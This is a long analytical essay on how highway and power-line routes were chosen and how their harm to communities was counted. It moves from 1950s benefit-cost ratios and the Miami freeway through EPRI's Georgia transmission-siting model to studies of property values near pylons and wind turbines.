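Benefit analysis usually came late in route selection. National design standards already called for several main roads to converge near each city's business district, where the older, poorer housing often stood. *Location Needs to Get Full Benefits From Freeways* (1957) describes the usual order of work: traffic surveys set the general location, then terrain, land and construction costs narrowed it. If more than one route was still feasible, engineers used the benefit analysis to choose the final line. Winfrey adds that most analyses compared versions of a project that officials had already accepted and seldom addressed whether to build it.

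The preference for cheap land was also older than the manual. The president's message to Congress with *Interregional Highways*, the 1944 report that proposed the network, suggested surveying two or three roughly equal routes and choosing the one with the cheapest land. This was a sensible precaution, since owners who knew the exact route in advance would raise their prices. Engineering advice for surveyors from 1958, quoted at length in *The Use of Diagrams in Highway Route Location* (Alexander and Manheim, 1962), was likewise to avoid high-priced property where cheaper land was available. The same passage advised against routes that affected churches and schools or destroyed buildings, so cost wasn't the only consideration in the written advice.

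Benefit-cost ratios were also easy to manipulate. Grant and Oglesby give an example in which one route costs $3 million more than another and its benefits grow over 25 years. The ratio is 1.67 with no interest, 1.02 at 3.5% and 0.67 at 7%, so the analyst's choice of interest rate decides whether the route passes. Nearly half the studies they reviewed used no interest. Winfrey warned that anyone willing to manipulate such factors could get almost any answer. A department that had already chosen a route could therefore produce a ratio to support it.

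Optimization in the modern sense had hardly begun. Turner (1978) credits Paul Roberts with foresight for proposing in 1957 that engineers use digital terrain models to locate highways, but most of the comparisons covered a handful of routes that engineers had drawn by hand. The benefit ratio was partly to blame, because it hid residents' losses at the last step. The people who directed the roads towards city centres were more to blame, as was a federal programme that paid 90% of the cost of an interstate but much less towards the alternatives. In one of Grant and Oglesby's cases, the analyst overlooked the option to improve the existing highway and add a cheap local road, probably because federal money wouldn't pay for the local road.

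### Miami and the question of intent

Miami is one of the best-documented cases because of Mohl's research. In 1955 the city's planners proposed an expressway along a railway at the edge of Overtown, the centre of Black life and business in the city. The following year the state's consultants moved the route west, into Overtown itself, saying this would leave the downtown business district room to expand. The road became Interstate 95, and Mohl estimates that a single interchange destroyed the homes of about 10,000 people.

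The consultants explained the change of route as a way to give downtown room to expand westwards. Downtown could expand that way only onto land where people in Overtown lived, so the plan assumed that many of them would leave. Their removal was therefore part of the new route's purpose, which makes it intended harm in the sense used here. Cheap land explains the change less well, since a railway corridor usually has few homes to buy.

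Racial intent is a strong inference from the pattern of events, though the pattern doesn't show what the consultants thought in 1956. In 1937 George Merrick, a developer who led the county's planning board, proposed moving every Black family out of the city. Local leaders returned to the idea of clearing Overtown over the next two decades. Powerful people wanted the residents gone, and the route gave them much of what they wanted. The inference would be even stronger if the abandoned railway route turned out to have been cheaper.

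Officials in many other cities openly promoted highways as slum clearance. They counted the demolition of poor people's housing as a benefit, which amounts to giving those homes a negative weight. Some believed the tenants would end up somewhere better, but the destruction was still deliberate, and so not a side effect.

When planners chose a route for its low land prices without counting tenants' losses, the harm to tenants was a side effect. Discrimination could still affect the route through those prices, because lenders had long refused mortgages in Black districts and segregation limited who could buy homes and where. An engineer with no racial views who minimized land costs would still have chosen a route influenced by that discrimination. Most cities' records probably contain evidence of both deliberate discrimination and side effects.

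### What the statistics show

According to a widely used federal estimate, building the interstates displaced more than 475,000 households, or over a million people. A national commission reported in the late 1960s that federal highway building had destroyed at least 330,000 urban homes between 1957 and 1968. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but they suggest the same scale. Neither shows how many homes better routes would have saved, since almost any road into a built-up city centre destroys some. Both also exclude people who stayed and lived beside the new roads.

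Residents of at least 50 cities protested in what became known as the freeway revolts. To look for the protests' effect on routes, Brinkman and Lin compared the federal government's 1955 plan for 50 cities with the roads that engineers built. For each census tract, a small area used for counting population, they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest completed one. If engineers had followed the plan exactly, the correlation between the two distances would be 1.

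| Freeways open by | All tracts | Tracts within ten miles of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | above 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1993 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Roads departed furthest from the plan near city centres, and the gap grew as later laws required hearings and reviews. No systematic record exists of where and when people protested, so the evidence linking these departures to the revolts is indirect. Brinkman and Lin considered whether planners had built the easy sections first but found little sign of it, partly because hardly anyone had expected the opposition.

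Later freeways increasingly followed rivers, coasts and railways, but they also increasingly went through neighbourhoods that had been less dense, more Black and less educated. Brinkman and Lin suggest that land there may have been cheaper, or that residents may have been less able to use the new rights to object, but their data can't show which. If residents were less able to object, a reform meant to protect neighbourhoods moved some of the harm to people with less political influence, much as the campaign against an airport at Cublington moved the proposed third London airport to a less populous coast.

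Brinkman and Lin measured the harm by following neighbourhoods in 64 metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2010. Near city centres, neighbourhoods beside a freeway declined more than others at the same distance from the centre. In the suburbs, the effect was weaker or even positive. This makes sense because people in central districts already lived close to jobs, so they gained little access in return for the noise, pollution and severed streets.

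They then fitted a model of where people live and work to data for Chicago in 2000. The part of a neighbourhood's attractiveness that jobs, travel and land prices didn't explain was 18% lower next to a freeway, and 95% of this effect had faded by 2.4 miles. If it fades exponentially, the loss half a mile away is still about 10%. In a simulation, removing the local harm while keeping the faster journeys raised welfare by the equivalent of about 5% of income. Half of the harm came from freeways disrupting short trips across them.

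An estimate like this can include harm from other causes near freeways. For example, planners might have chosen neighbourhoods that were going to decline anyway. Brinkman and Lin ran statistical tests that suggest planners didn't do this, and found some evidence that they favoured places with better prospects. Brinkman and Lin also found no sign that businesses had moved into central neighbourhoods and pushed residents out. The 5% figure depends on a model of one city, but the finding that central neighbourhoods lost more than they gained has wider support. Brinkman and Lin think the freeways probably still brought net benefits to regions or the country as a whole, so their results support changing routes and designs more than rejecting the entire programme.

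*Urban highways are barriers to social ties* (2025), by Luca Maria Aiello and colleagues, used the locations of social media users in the 50 largest US cities to compare the number of highways between connected users with the number expected if highways made no difference. People had fewer connections across highways, especially over short distances. The data can't show that the roads caused the separation, because some highways followed existing racial boundaries. But the result fits Brinkman and Lin's finding on severed trips, and the 1952 ratio did not count any of the losses it describes.

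### Maps with more than cost on them

Some engineers tried to map the missing effects. Alexander and Manheim studied a stretch of Interstate 91 between Springfield and Northampton, Massachusetts, and listed 26 requirements for it, including earthworks, travel time, noise, air pollution and the integrity of small communities. They drew a map for each requirement, with good places for the road in black and bad places in white. A computer program then sorted the requirements into small groups whose members conflicted strongly with one another. The researchers photographically overlaid the maps in each group, redrew the result to bring out a continuous line, and combined the groups in the same way until one route remained.

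They rejected Roberts's proposal to add everything up in dollars because a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone and the value of a life against money depends on the situation. They also found that changing the weight of a map by as much as ten times left the basic pattern intact. This is less reassuring than it sounds because somebody redrew the pattern by hand at every stage and decided which parts to strengthen, and those decisions partly served as weights.

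Requirement 18 covered losses that money can't compensate for, including the destruction of communities and of sound low-rent housing. The researchers lacked the detailed information to map these losses, so the map came out almost uniformly grey. Because it showed nearly every place as the same, low-rent housing had almost no influence on the route. Meanwhile, the maps for land cost and lost tax revenue steered the route away from valuable property, and the method did protect towns from being cut in half.

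The landscape architect Ian McHarg used a similar method in the 1960s for the Richmond Parkway on Staten Island, New York. For each of several values, such as wildlife, scenery, recreation, institutions and housing, he graded the land in three tones on a transparent map, then stacked the maps. The darkest areas had the most social value, so the road belonged in the lightest corridor. According to CSISS's *Ian McHarg*, his route would have run west of the Greenbelt and spared its forest and parks, but nobody acted on his proposal or any other, and the parkway remains unfinished. A later method for routing power lines derives from these maps.

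McHarg's maps counted forests and parks, which the benefit ratio had never done. The improvement was doubtful for homes, because he graded residential areas by market price and added land value as another layer, so an expensive suburb was dark on two maps and a poor district was light on both. Stacking the maps also gave a step of tone the same weight on every map, which is the kind of fixed weighting that Alexander and Manheim had objected to.

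*Latest Methods of Determining Urban Highway Routes* (1967) reports that several cities were using rating methods to score freeway routes on community, social and aesthetic effects. It acknowledges that planners had often given these effects too little weight.

### Parks protected, homes exposed

Congress gave parks stronger protection. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966 bars the transportation secretary from approving a road that uses a public park, wildlife refuge or historic site unless there is no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the project includes all possible planning to limit the damage. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied it to Interstate 40, which the government planned to run through Overton Park in Memphis.

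In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, the government argued that "prudent" allowed an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The Court disagreed because that weighing would nearly always favor building through parks. The public already owns the land, and "people do not live or work in parks", so a route through one is cheap and displaces nobody. The Court held that officials could use parkland only in truly unusual cases, such as when the cost or community disruption of the alternatives reached "extraordinary magnitudes", which made the protection of parks close to a hard constraint.

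The Court's reasoning also shows where the road might go instead. Suppose a city has three possible routes.

| Route | Land cost, $ million | Homes taken | Total if each home lost adds $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-rent district | 8 | 500 | 20.5 |
| Industrial strip | 14 | 40 | 15 |

Without Section 4(f), the cheapest route goes through the park and takes no homes. With the park off limits and homes counted only at their purchase price, the cheapest route goes through the low-rent district and takes 500 homes. The road moves to the industrial strip only if each lost home adds more than about $13,000 to the total cost.

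The exception for community disruption could prevent roads from being moved from parkland to homes, but only where the disruption is extreme. That move didn't happen in Memphis. The state never built the road through the park and eventually routed Interstate 40 around the city on an existing loop, though it had already demolished homes in the neighbourhood next to the park. It is unclear how often Section 4(f) pushed other roads towards homes. The later shift towards Black and less educated neighbourhoods is consistent with such an effect, but also with cheap land and unequal political power. Federal rules now list severe disruption of established communities, and severe and disproportionate harm to minority or low-income residents, among the reasons for rejecting an alternative to using parkland.

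A 1962 act allowed states to pay a displaced family up to $200 for moving. The Uniform Relocation Act of 1970 required much larger payments, up to $15,000 for homeowners and $4,000 for tenants on top of moving costs, and comparable housing had to be available before residents were displaced. Highway agencies now had to pay for part of the residents' loss, which made routes through homes more expensive. In the earlier example, an extra $2,000 per household would have been enough to move the road out of the poor district. The payments didn't cover the loss of customers or neighbours, and people who remained beside the road weren't eligible.

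The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires agencies to publish the effects of a major project and of its alternatives, but they may still choose a harmful one. The Metropole's *The Myth and the Truth about Interstate Highways* (2021) cites a 1998 Federal Highway Administration policy that addressed race and poverty directly, requiring the agency's work to incorporate justice for minority and low-income groups. That policy rested on a 1994 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Protections based on executive orders are easier to remove than Section 4(f), which only Congress can repeal.

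### Alignment software for roads and railways

The manual that began with the 1952 ratio changed slowly. The titles of its 1977 and 2003 successors mentioned only user benefits, and non-user benefits first appeared in the title of AASHTO's *User and Non-User Benefit Analysis for Highways* (2010). A Federal Highway Administration model that ranks improvements to existing roads by benefit-cost ratio counts lower vehicle emissions as a benefit to society. Emissions harm people living nearby, but measuring them does not show whether a road divides a district.

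Alignment software does the part of the job that engineers once did with pencils, which is to find the line itself. In Maryland, Manoj Jha, Paul Schonfeld and their colleagues developed a widely cited method from about 2000. Their program generates many possible alignments, scores each one, combines features of the best and repeats. In simplified form, the score is

$$C=C_{\text{users}}+C_{\text{land}}+C_{\text{earthworks}}+C_{\text{structures}}+C_{\text{length}}+\text{penalties}.$$

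The program calculates land cost property by property from a digital map, including buildings and damage to the part of a property that remains. The calculation is far more precise than anything available in 1959, but it covers much the same costs that Winfrey described. The program accounts for effects on communities mainly through the penalties and through areas the user marks as off limits, such as wetlands, historic places or housing.

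Railway software works similarly. California's high-speed rail planners used Quantm, a commercial program for roads and railways, in the 2000s. It lets engineers mark areas to avoid or assign them an extra cost. Researchers in China, some working with Schonfeld, have developed programs for mountain railways that minimize construction cost while avoiding forbidden zones. In both cases, a village that nobody has marked counts only as the cost of buying its land.

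There is little independent evidence on how well this works for residents. Most published tests come from the people who developed the programs and usually emphasize savings in construction cost. A more useful test would run the software on finished projects, using the data available at the time, and compare the number and value of the homes on its routes with those on the routes engineers chose. Value matters because a program that tries thousands of lines is much more likely to find the cheapest route through a poor district than an engineer comparing three hand-drawn lines in 1959.

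## Power line routing: how community impact was written into the map

Power companies had a practical reason to put communities on their maps, because opposition can delay a line for years. The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry, cites an earlier industry survey in which 88% of respondents from electric utilities said their company had met opposition from the public and landowners (EPRI, 2006). Environmental obstacles came second, at 65%. The survey counted respondents rather than lines, so it shows that opposition was widespread but not how many routes people fought, or how hard.

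The Holford Rules of 1959, named after the planner William Holford, guided the routes of Britain's new high-voltage network without using numbers. Under the first rule, engineers should avoid the areas of highest amenity value altogether if they can, even if the line becomes somewhat longer. The rule sets no limit on the extra length, so engineers have to argue each case. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) plans Britain's grid. Its *Electricity Transmission Design Principles* (2026) describes the rules as still the cornerstone of new proposals, but acknowledges that different parties interpret them differently.

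In 2002 EPRI and the Georgia Transmission Corporation (GTC), a cooperative that carries power to 39 local electricity cooperatives, set out to replace that kind of argument with calculations, so that decisions would be "quantifiable, consistent and defensible". Their method automates Ian McHarg's stacked maps and uses a least-cost path to find routes. Unlike the highway engineers' benefit ratio, it includes separate data on homes, churches and schools.

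### From satellite image to corridor

GTC starts with two endpoints and a satellite map divided into cells 30 metres across. Analysts first remove *avoidance areas* such as airports, military bases, parks, listed historic sites and lakes too wide to span. They then score the remaining land from 1 (most suitable) to 9 (least suitable) in three ways, one for each kind of route.

| Land | Cross-country route | Route beside roads | Route beside existing lines |
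|---|---|---|---|
| Open land, forest, farmland | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Main and secondary roads | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Existing power line corridors | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Open water | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Urban land, wetland, interstate highways, steep slopes | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A single least-cost path would be too narrow to study, so the software maps a band around it. For each cell $x$ it calculates

$$T(x)=A(x)+Z(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the lowest total score of any route from the start to $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the lowest total from $x$ to the end. $T(x)$ is therefore the cost of the best route that passes through that cell. The analysts keep the cells with the lowest totals and draw the boundary at the first clear break in the distribution, usually somewhere in the lowest 1 to 5%. The three bands together form the *macro corridor*, which can be more than a mile wide.

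This is a map of near-optimal alternatives, and it has the same weakness as the cost allowance in Brill's county. GTC buys detailed aerial photographs only for land inside the macro corridor, so if the route that would best suit local people lies just outside, nobody collects the data that would show it. The satellite map also shows rural homes poorly. It has a class for urban land, but a cell containing a lone farmhouse can easily be classified as forest or pasture, and the analysts don't plot individual buildings until the next stage.

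EPRI and GTC checked this first stage on twelve lines that GTC had already finished. Every route GTC had considered for them fell within the best 5% of the new map. (A later chapter of the report gives the number of test projects as 17, with seven used to test the later stages.) The map could therefore reproduce the judgement of GTC's own engineers, but the test had no independent measure of harm, so it couldn't show whether that judgement was good for residents. The team had also picked projects that were on schedule, within budget and low in adverse impact. That presumably left out the lines that people had fought hardest, which would have been the most demanding test of the new method.

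### Three points of view

Inside the macro corridor, analysts work with cells 15 feet across and a longer list of avoidance areas, which now includes every building, a buffer around each one, and the grounds of schools, day-care centres, churches and cemeteries. These are nearly hard constraints. EPRI allows a siting team to reopen an avoidance area if it has specific, quantitative reasons, and the ban on military bases does not apply along a road at the base's edge.

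Groups of stakeholders set the remaining scores using the *Delphi process*, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants first discuss a map layer freely, then score its features on a questionnaire. They see a statistical summary of everyone's answers, discuss the outliers and score again. The resulting scores for distance from buildings were 9 within 300 feet, 4.2 from 300 to 600 feet, 2.6 from 600 to 900, 1.8 from 900 to 1,200, and 1 beyond that.

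To weight the layers, participants compare them two at a time and rate the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose they rate building density 3 against land use and 6 against lakes, and land use 2 against lakes. The weights are then in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. Real ratings are seldom this consistent, so the analysts put them in a table, divide each by its column total and calculate the weights from the row sums.

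The calculation is straightforward, but the questions are vague. In one, participants must decide whether it is more important to avoid areas of high building density or to avoid lakes and ponds, without knowing how many buildings or how much water is involved. A sensible answer would depend on both. The scale also converts "moderately more important" into a factor of three, which participants may not have meant.

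EPRI grouped the layers into three perspectives, with these final weights:

| Built environment | % | Natural environment | % | Engineering | % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building density | 37.4 | Wildlife habitat | 36.0 | Existing lines, roads, pipelines | 48.3 |
| Land use | 19.1 | Streams and wetlands | 20.9 | Orchards and irrigated fields | 42.6 |
| Historic buildings | 13.9 | Land cover | 20.9 | Slope | 9.1 |
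| Distance from buildings | 11.5 | Public lands | 16.0 | | |
| Property and field edges | 8.0 | Floodplain | 6.2 | | |
| Proposed development | 6.3 | | | | |
| Lakes and ponds | 3.8 | | | | |

The software produces four corridors from each cell's weighted scores for the built-environment ($B$), natural ($N$) and engineering ($E$) perspectives. The built-environment corridor minimizes $(5B+N+E)/7$, the natural and engineering corridors apply the factor of five to $N$ and $E$ respectively, and the fourth uses the plain average $(B+N+E)/3$. EPRI reports that the team chose five after testing because it was large enough to produce distinct corridors while leaving the other two perspectives some influence. Because each corridor reflects a different stated priority, planners don't have to agree in advance on how much a home is worth relative to a wetland.

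The published numbers can be used to work out how the method affects a particular household, such as a farmhouse next to an existing power line on land the map classes as undeveloped. Being within 300 feet of the house raises a cell's distance score from 1 to 9. If the house also raises the local building density by one class, the density score goes from 1 to 3. Running the new line beside the old one lowers the infrastructure score from 5.5 to 1.4.

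| | Plain average | Built-environment corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the farmhouse | +0.56 | +1.19 |
| Following the existing line | −0.66 | −0.28 |
| Net change | −0.10 | +0.91 |

In the plain average, the family that already lives beside one line gets the second, because following the old line lowers the score more than the house raises it. In the built-environment corridor, the new line avoids the house. A pecan orchard adds 1.14 in the plain average, about twice as much as the farmhouse, because EPRI counts orchards and irrigation equipment as expensive engineering obstacles.

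### Choosing one route

GTC's staff then draw buildable routes inside the corridors and compare them on a second set of measures. They rescale each measure so that the best route scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

$$n_r=\frac{x_r-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

Within the built environment, the number of households that would have to move has a weight of 44.3%, and the number of houses within 300 feet has a weight of 13.1%. In one of EPRI's examples, each of the six routes displaces either one household or none, and the number of houses nearby ranges from 5 to 37. Moving one household therefore counts more than three times as much as putting 32 extra houses near the line. That may be right, but if the worst route displaced a hundred households, its relocation score would still be 1 and the weight would still be 44.3%, because the rescaling removes the size of the harm.

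In the last step, members of the siting team rate the best few routes on visual impact, community concerns, risk of delay, permits and access for construction. EPRI calls visual impact a top community concern, but it is considered only at this step, and the map has no layer for who would see the towers.

A worked case from rural south Georgia shows how much this step can matter. Route A had the best total on the measured criteria, with 0.19 against 0.26 for Route D and 0.28 for Route B (lower is better). The team's ratings then put D slightly ahead, with a score of 1.5 against 1.6 for A, and D became GTC's preferred route. The team had rated D worse than A on community issues but better on access for construction and maintenance, and it gave access a weight of 30% and community issues 20%. In the report's other example, those weights are 10% and 25%. With that example's full set of weights,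 A would have won with a score of 0.90 against 1.05 for D.

Environmental justice, meaning whether a line falls disproportionately on minority or low-income residents, does not influence the choice of route. GTC has a consultant check census data only for projects with federal money, and only after the alternative routes are drawn. Under EPRI's guidelines, the company will use the findings in its risk analysis, not in selecting the route. If the chosen route has a serious effect, the company has to notify a federal agency and may have to mitigate the harm. One argument for keeping race and income out of a cost surface is that a weight on either would be hard to defend in court. But even if the company used the findings to select a route, it could only choose among routes drawn without them.

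### Who set the weights

EPRI says that more than 400 stakeholders took part across five workshops. The broad invitation list includes the Sierra Club, the Georgia Farm Bureau, home builders, wildlife agencies and a group called Homeowners Opposing Powerline Encroachment. Several of the residents' groups come from the suburbs of Atlanta, and the list includes no tenants' group or civil rights organization. A large share of the invitees are power companies.

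The number 400 also suggests more influence for outsiders than they seem to have had. According to the report's account of the meetings, participants set scores and weights at two of the workshops. Outside stakeholders met in June 2003, and staff of Georgia's three main transmission companies met that August. EPRI prints both sets of weights beside the final ones. For the built environment, in percent, they were:

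| Layer | Outside stakeholders, June | Utility staff, August | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building density | 8.5 | 31.3 | 37.4 |
| Distance from buildings | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Historic buildings | 16.5 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Schools, day-care centres, churches | 25.4 | 32.3 | Avoidance areas |
| Visual vulnerability | 14.7 | None | None |
| Distance from avoidance areas | 21.3 | None | None |
| Land use | None | None | 19.1 |
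| Other layers | 5.4 | 15.2 | 18.1 |

For every layer kept from August, the final weight is about 1.2 times what the utility staff chose. The engineering weights for infrastructure and irrigated land are identical to theirs, and most of the natural-environment weights keep the same proportions. The final model is therefore largely the utility staff's, with schools and churches moved to the avoidance list and the addition of a land-use layer that stakeholders had requested. EPRI says the team tried both sets of weights on finished projects and made changes where the results looked inconsistent or a criterion was missing.

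Some of the changes helped residents. Keeping the line off school grounds altogether protects them more than any weight would. But the final model dropped the visual vulnerability layer, which the outside stakeholders had wanted weighted at 14.7%. They had also given building density and distance from buildings almost equal weight, whereas the final model gives density more than three times as much. This favours people who live close together, because a subdivision scores badly on both layers and the line goes elsewhere, while an isolated house scores badly only on the distance layer, which has less weight.

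Other utilities saw the method in January 2004. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave average ratings of about 4.1 for the general approach and 2.6 for their likelihood of adopting it. A respondent from the American Transmission Company thought it would reassure the public that routing wasn't arbitrary. One from Nashville Electric Service considered it a strength that the method could reduce public involvement. Several others complained that there was too little public involvement already, and a Georgia utility observed that one group with strong opinions could sway the Delphi scores.

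### The burden on rural land

The scores push lines towards open land, forest and farms, partly by design. A line across a field affects fewer people than a line through a suburb, and a farmer can usually still grow crops or graze animals underneath it. A planner who counted every person equally would probably send most lines through the countryside too.

Still, a score of 1 doesn't mean the harm is small. Because 1 is the lowest score, a cross-country route can reduce its total over such land only by becoming shorter. The second stage is more careful, scoring natural hardwood forest at 9, but it gives pine plantations and row crops only 2.2. For a family that lives off its timber, the plantation may be the most valuable thing it owns, and trees can't grow back under a power line. Georgia law lets utilities take land without the owner's consent, subject to compensation and court review.

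The best defence of the method is that outsiders can make these criticisms. The New York fire analysts and the highway departments made comparable judgements, and critics had to reconstruct many of them years later. EPRI published its scores, its weights and even the weights it rejected. Readers can also find plain mistakes that no resident would have caught by arguing with an engineer who routed by experience. In one of EPRI's example tables, the miles that a route runs beside existing lines enter the total as raw mileage instead of on the scale from 0 to 1. The route that followed existing lines furthest therefore received the largest penalty for doing so, although the method is supposed to reward it.

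### East Central Georgia, 2004 to 2025

A group of lines east of Atlanta, which GTC began planning in 2004, is one real application in which to check how much of this openness remains in practice. The largest is a 46.5-mile, 500-kilovolt line with 203 steel towers. The Rural Utilities Service, the federal agency that GTC planned to ask for a loan, sets out the history in its *Environmental Assessment East Central Georgia Reliability Projects* (2025).

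The agency held three public meetings about the macro corridors in April 2006, but these bands of land were so wide that many residents couldn't have known whether the line would affect them. GTC then generated the four kinds of corridor, drew routes and picked the ones it preferred. After that, it briefed local officials, contacted the owners whose land it needed and held its own public meetings, in the summer of 2007. Residents were by then commenting on a route the company had already chosen, though it did make adjustments after the meetings.

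The 2008 recession removed the need for the project, but GTC kept buying land until 2013. It revived the plan in 2023, mainly because new solar plants and changed power flows were expected to overload existing lines. The company held four more public meetings that autumn. By then it owned nearly all the land, and later route changes mostly affected one property and parts of one of the smaller lines.

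*Summary of Routing and Siting Alternatives Analysis for the East Walton Plan* (Houston and Smith, 2025) describes the competing routes. Gayle Houston led the analysis for GTC from 2006 to 2008, and Christopher Smith summarized it in 2023.

| Line | Route | Miles | Houses within 300 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Walton–Rockville (500 kV) | Western | 43.5 | 11 |
| | Eastern | 45.8 | 27 |
| East Walton–Jacks Creek | Northern | 7.8 | 28 |
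| | Central | 7.7 | 32 |
| | Southern | 7.65 | 34 |
| Bethabara–East Walton | A | 11.6 | 45 |
| | B | 12 | 46 |
| | C | 9.7 | 30 |
| | D | 10.1 | 47 |

GTC chose the eastern route for the 500-kilovolt line because, according to the summary, it was the shortest and had the fewest houses nearby. By the figures above, the western route was shorter and had fewer houses nearby. The summary then describes the chosen route as 51.98 miles long with ten houses nearby, which doesn't match its earlier description or the length in the environmental assessment.

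It gives the same two reasons for the other two lines. No Jacks Creek route in the table fits both, because the shortest route has the most houses nearby and the longest has the fewest.

There may be innocent explanations. GTC moved parts of the routes after surveys and talks with owners, which could have moved the 500-kilovolt line away from some houses. The eastern route also passed the site of a planned switching station, while the western one would have needed another 2.15 miles of a second line to reach it. That is a sound engineering reason to prefer the eastern route, but it isn't among the reasons listed. Some figures may also have been copied, since the summary reports exactly ten houses and four other structures for the chosen Bethabara route too, although all four alternatives there had at least 30 houses nearby.

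Houston and Smith include a map of every corridor, but not the competing routes' scores or the siting team's ratings. A landowner on the eastern route can look up how the general method scores a pecan orchard, but she can't use the summary to check why the line crosses her land. EPRI's claim that decisions are "well documented and reproducible" is true of the model it published, but not of this record of the model's use.

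The finished routes are consistent with the scores. According to the Rural Utilities Service, about 58% of the 757 acres in the new rights-of-way is forest, 19% is pasture or cropland and 5% is developed. This is weak evidence of a bias towards rural land, since forest and pasture are the main land uses in the area and almost any route would cross a lot of both. The assessment says that farming can generally continue under the line but that forest can't remain, so the heaviest loss falls on forest, which scored 1 or 2 when GTC decided where to look.

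### Written reasons in place of weights

Britain has relied on written principles rather than numbers. NESO published its design principles in June 2026, on the recommendation of a government-appointed commissioner who wanted to cut the time needed to build transmission lines from 14 years to 7. Public inquiries had repeatedly reopened the same arguments about which technology a route needed. The principles therefore set out general choices in advance, including a starting presumption in favour of overhead lines, so that disputes over particular projects can focus on what is unusual about them.

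NESO describes the principles as guidance, not "a prescriptive checklist". Developers may depart from them but are expected to record their justification for any material departure. Under national policy in England and Wales, developers should have regard to the principles, but NESO can't force anyone to apply them. The principles also don't reopen decisions on projects that were already well advanced.

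A rule of this kind can address harms that nobody thought to map. If a line would spoil the view from a village, a planner can record that as a reason to move it, but GTC's software has no layer for it. Recorded reasons would also have exposed the trouble in East Central Georgia fairly quickly, because anyone with a ruler can test a claim that a route is the shortest. However, written reasons don't commit a developer to a fixed weighting of competing concerns. The developer can move a line to protect a view in one county and refuse to in the next, and both justifications may sound reasonable. With GTC's weights, an objector could at least show the inconsistency.

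The two approaches send lines to much the same places. NESO's suggestions for reducing a line's impact include avoiding densely populated areas and green spaces, and using lower towers. Avoiding densely populated areas moves the burden towards people in thinly populated countryside, as EPRI's density layer does. The testing was also similar. The three companies that own Britain's transmission network tried the principles on projects that had recently won consent, and NESO used what they learned to revise wording that was too narrow. NESO consulted more widely, however, taking comments on a draft in October 2025 from campaign groups, members of the public and others.

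The British guidance may have more force than its wording suggests because of how projects are funded. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has a separate scheme that turns some of the principles into pre-approved engineering solutions, and a company that adopts one gets its funding faster and with more certainty. The company can still propose something else, such as a costlier design that residents prefer, but it has to justify the choice. Ofgem allows minor changes based on local feedback. For larger changes, a developer in a hurry has a reason to keep to the standard design, and this incentive works like an unpublished weight in that design's favour.

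## How community costs are measured: house prices, surveys and records of opposition

GTC's weights recorded how important workshop participants thought homes were compared with lakes, not how much a family loses by living beside a power line. An optimizer can account for that loss only if someone expresses it as a number or as a boundary on the map. Economists usually estimate the number from house prices or surveys. Developers also have a reason to consider how likely the neighbours are to fight a project.

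### What a new facility does to house prices

Homes near a power line may be cheaper than homes farther away because of the line, or because the company built it where homes were already cheap. Comparing prices near the line before and after construction doesn't isolate its effect either, because prices also change across the whole market. Researchers therefore compare the price change near the line with the change farther away, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

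Suppose homes near a new line sold for an average of £200,000 before construction and £198,000 afterwards, while homes a few miles away rose from £250,000 to £275,000. The distant homes gained 10%. With the same gain, the nearby homes would have reached £220,000, so the estimated loss is £22,000, or 10%. Comparing only the nearby homes before and after construction would give a loss of 1%, and comparing nearby homes with distant ones after construction would give 28%.

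The method assumes that prices in both groups of homes would have followed the same trend without the line. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Brunner, Hoen and colleagues (2024) made this check in *Commercial wind turbines and residential home values*, using 496,054 sales within five miles of 428 American wind projects. They also placed imaginary wind projects in similar counties that had none, and repeated the analysis 1,100 times. The imaginary projects had no effect on average, and the estimated loss in home value within a mile of the real ones was far larger than chance would explain.

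Guo, Wenz and Auffhammer (2024), in *The visual effect of wind turbines on property values is small*, studied only the effect of seeing a turbine. They used elevation maps to identify American homes with a view of one, and compared their values with those of homes in the same area where the terrain blocked the view. Gibbons and Tang studied power lines, using housing sales in England and Wales and the high-voltage lines that National Grid built there between 1995 and 2017. Harleman (2024), in *Who bears the cost of renewable power transmission lines?*, examined a large Texas programme that connected windy and sunny areas to cities.

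| Study | Homes affected | Average fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | Within 1 mile of a turbine | 11% |
| | 1 to 2 miles away | 3%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| Guo and colleagues | Turbine in view within 10 km | 1.1% |
| | Turbine in view within 1.5 km | Up to 8% |
| Gibbons and Tang | Within 300 metres of new pylons | 10% |
| | Within 1.2 km | 3.6% |
| Harleman | Within 500 metres of a line that doesn't cross the property | Up to 10% |

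*Are friends electric?* (Tang and Gibbons, 2024), the final version of the pylon study, estimates that homes up to 1.5 km from pylons lose an average of 3.9% of their value. A simple comparison of near and far homes had shown no effect, so a planner relying on it would have given pylons a weight of zero.

The two turbine estimates are more consistent than they appear in the table. The 11% includes the effects of noise, flickering shadows and fear of future effects, while the 1.1% covers only the view and averages it over a much larger area. The studies also measure price changes from different points. Brunner and colleagues start at the announcement of a project and find that prices within a mile fall by about 15% in two years, then recover to about 2% below normal by the ninth year. Guo and colleagues start at installation, so their "before" price already includes any loss since the announcement.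 They also find that the effect fades, and they detect none for turbines installed after 2017.

A planner who used only the long-run change in house prices would count almost no cost, even though a family that had to sell in the second year took most of the loss. Brunner and colleagues suggest that prices may recover partly because people who like turbines move in, in which case the recovery does not compensate the earlier residents.

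The evidence on how wind turbines affect rural house prices is weak. Brunner and colleagues find a loss of about 15% within a mile of turbines in counties belonging to metropolitan areas of 250,000 people or more, and almost none elsewhere. But the margin of error for the less populous counties runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 9%. They also had to drop places with too few sales to compare. These data are too limited to rule out harm to rural homes, so they don't justify giving those homes no weight in a siting model.

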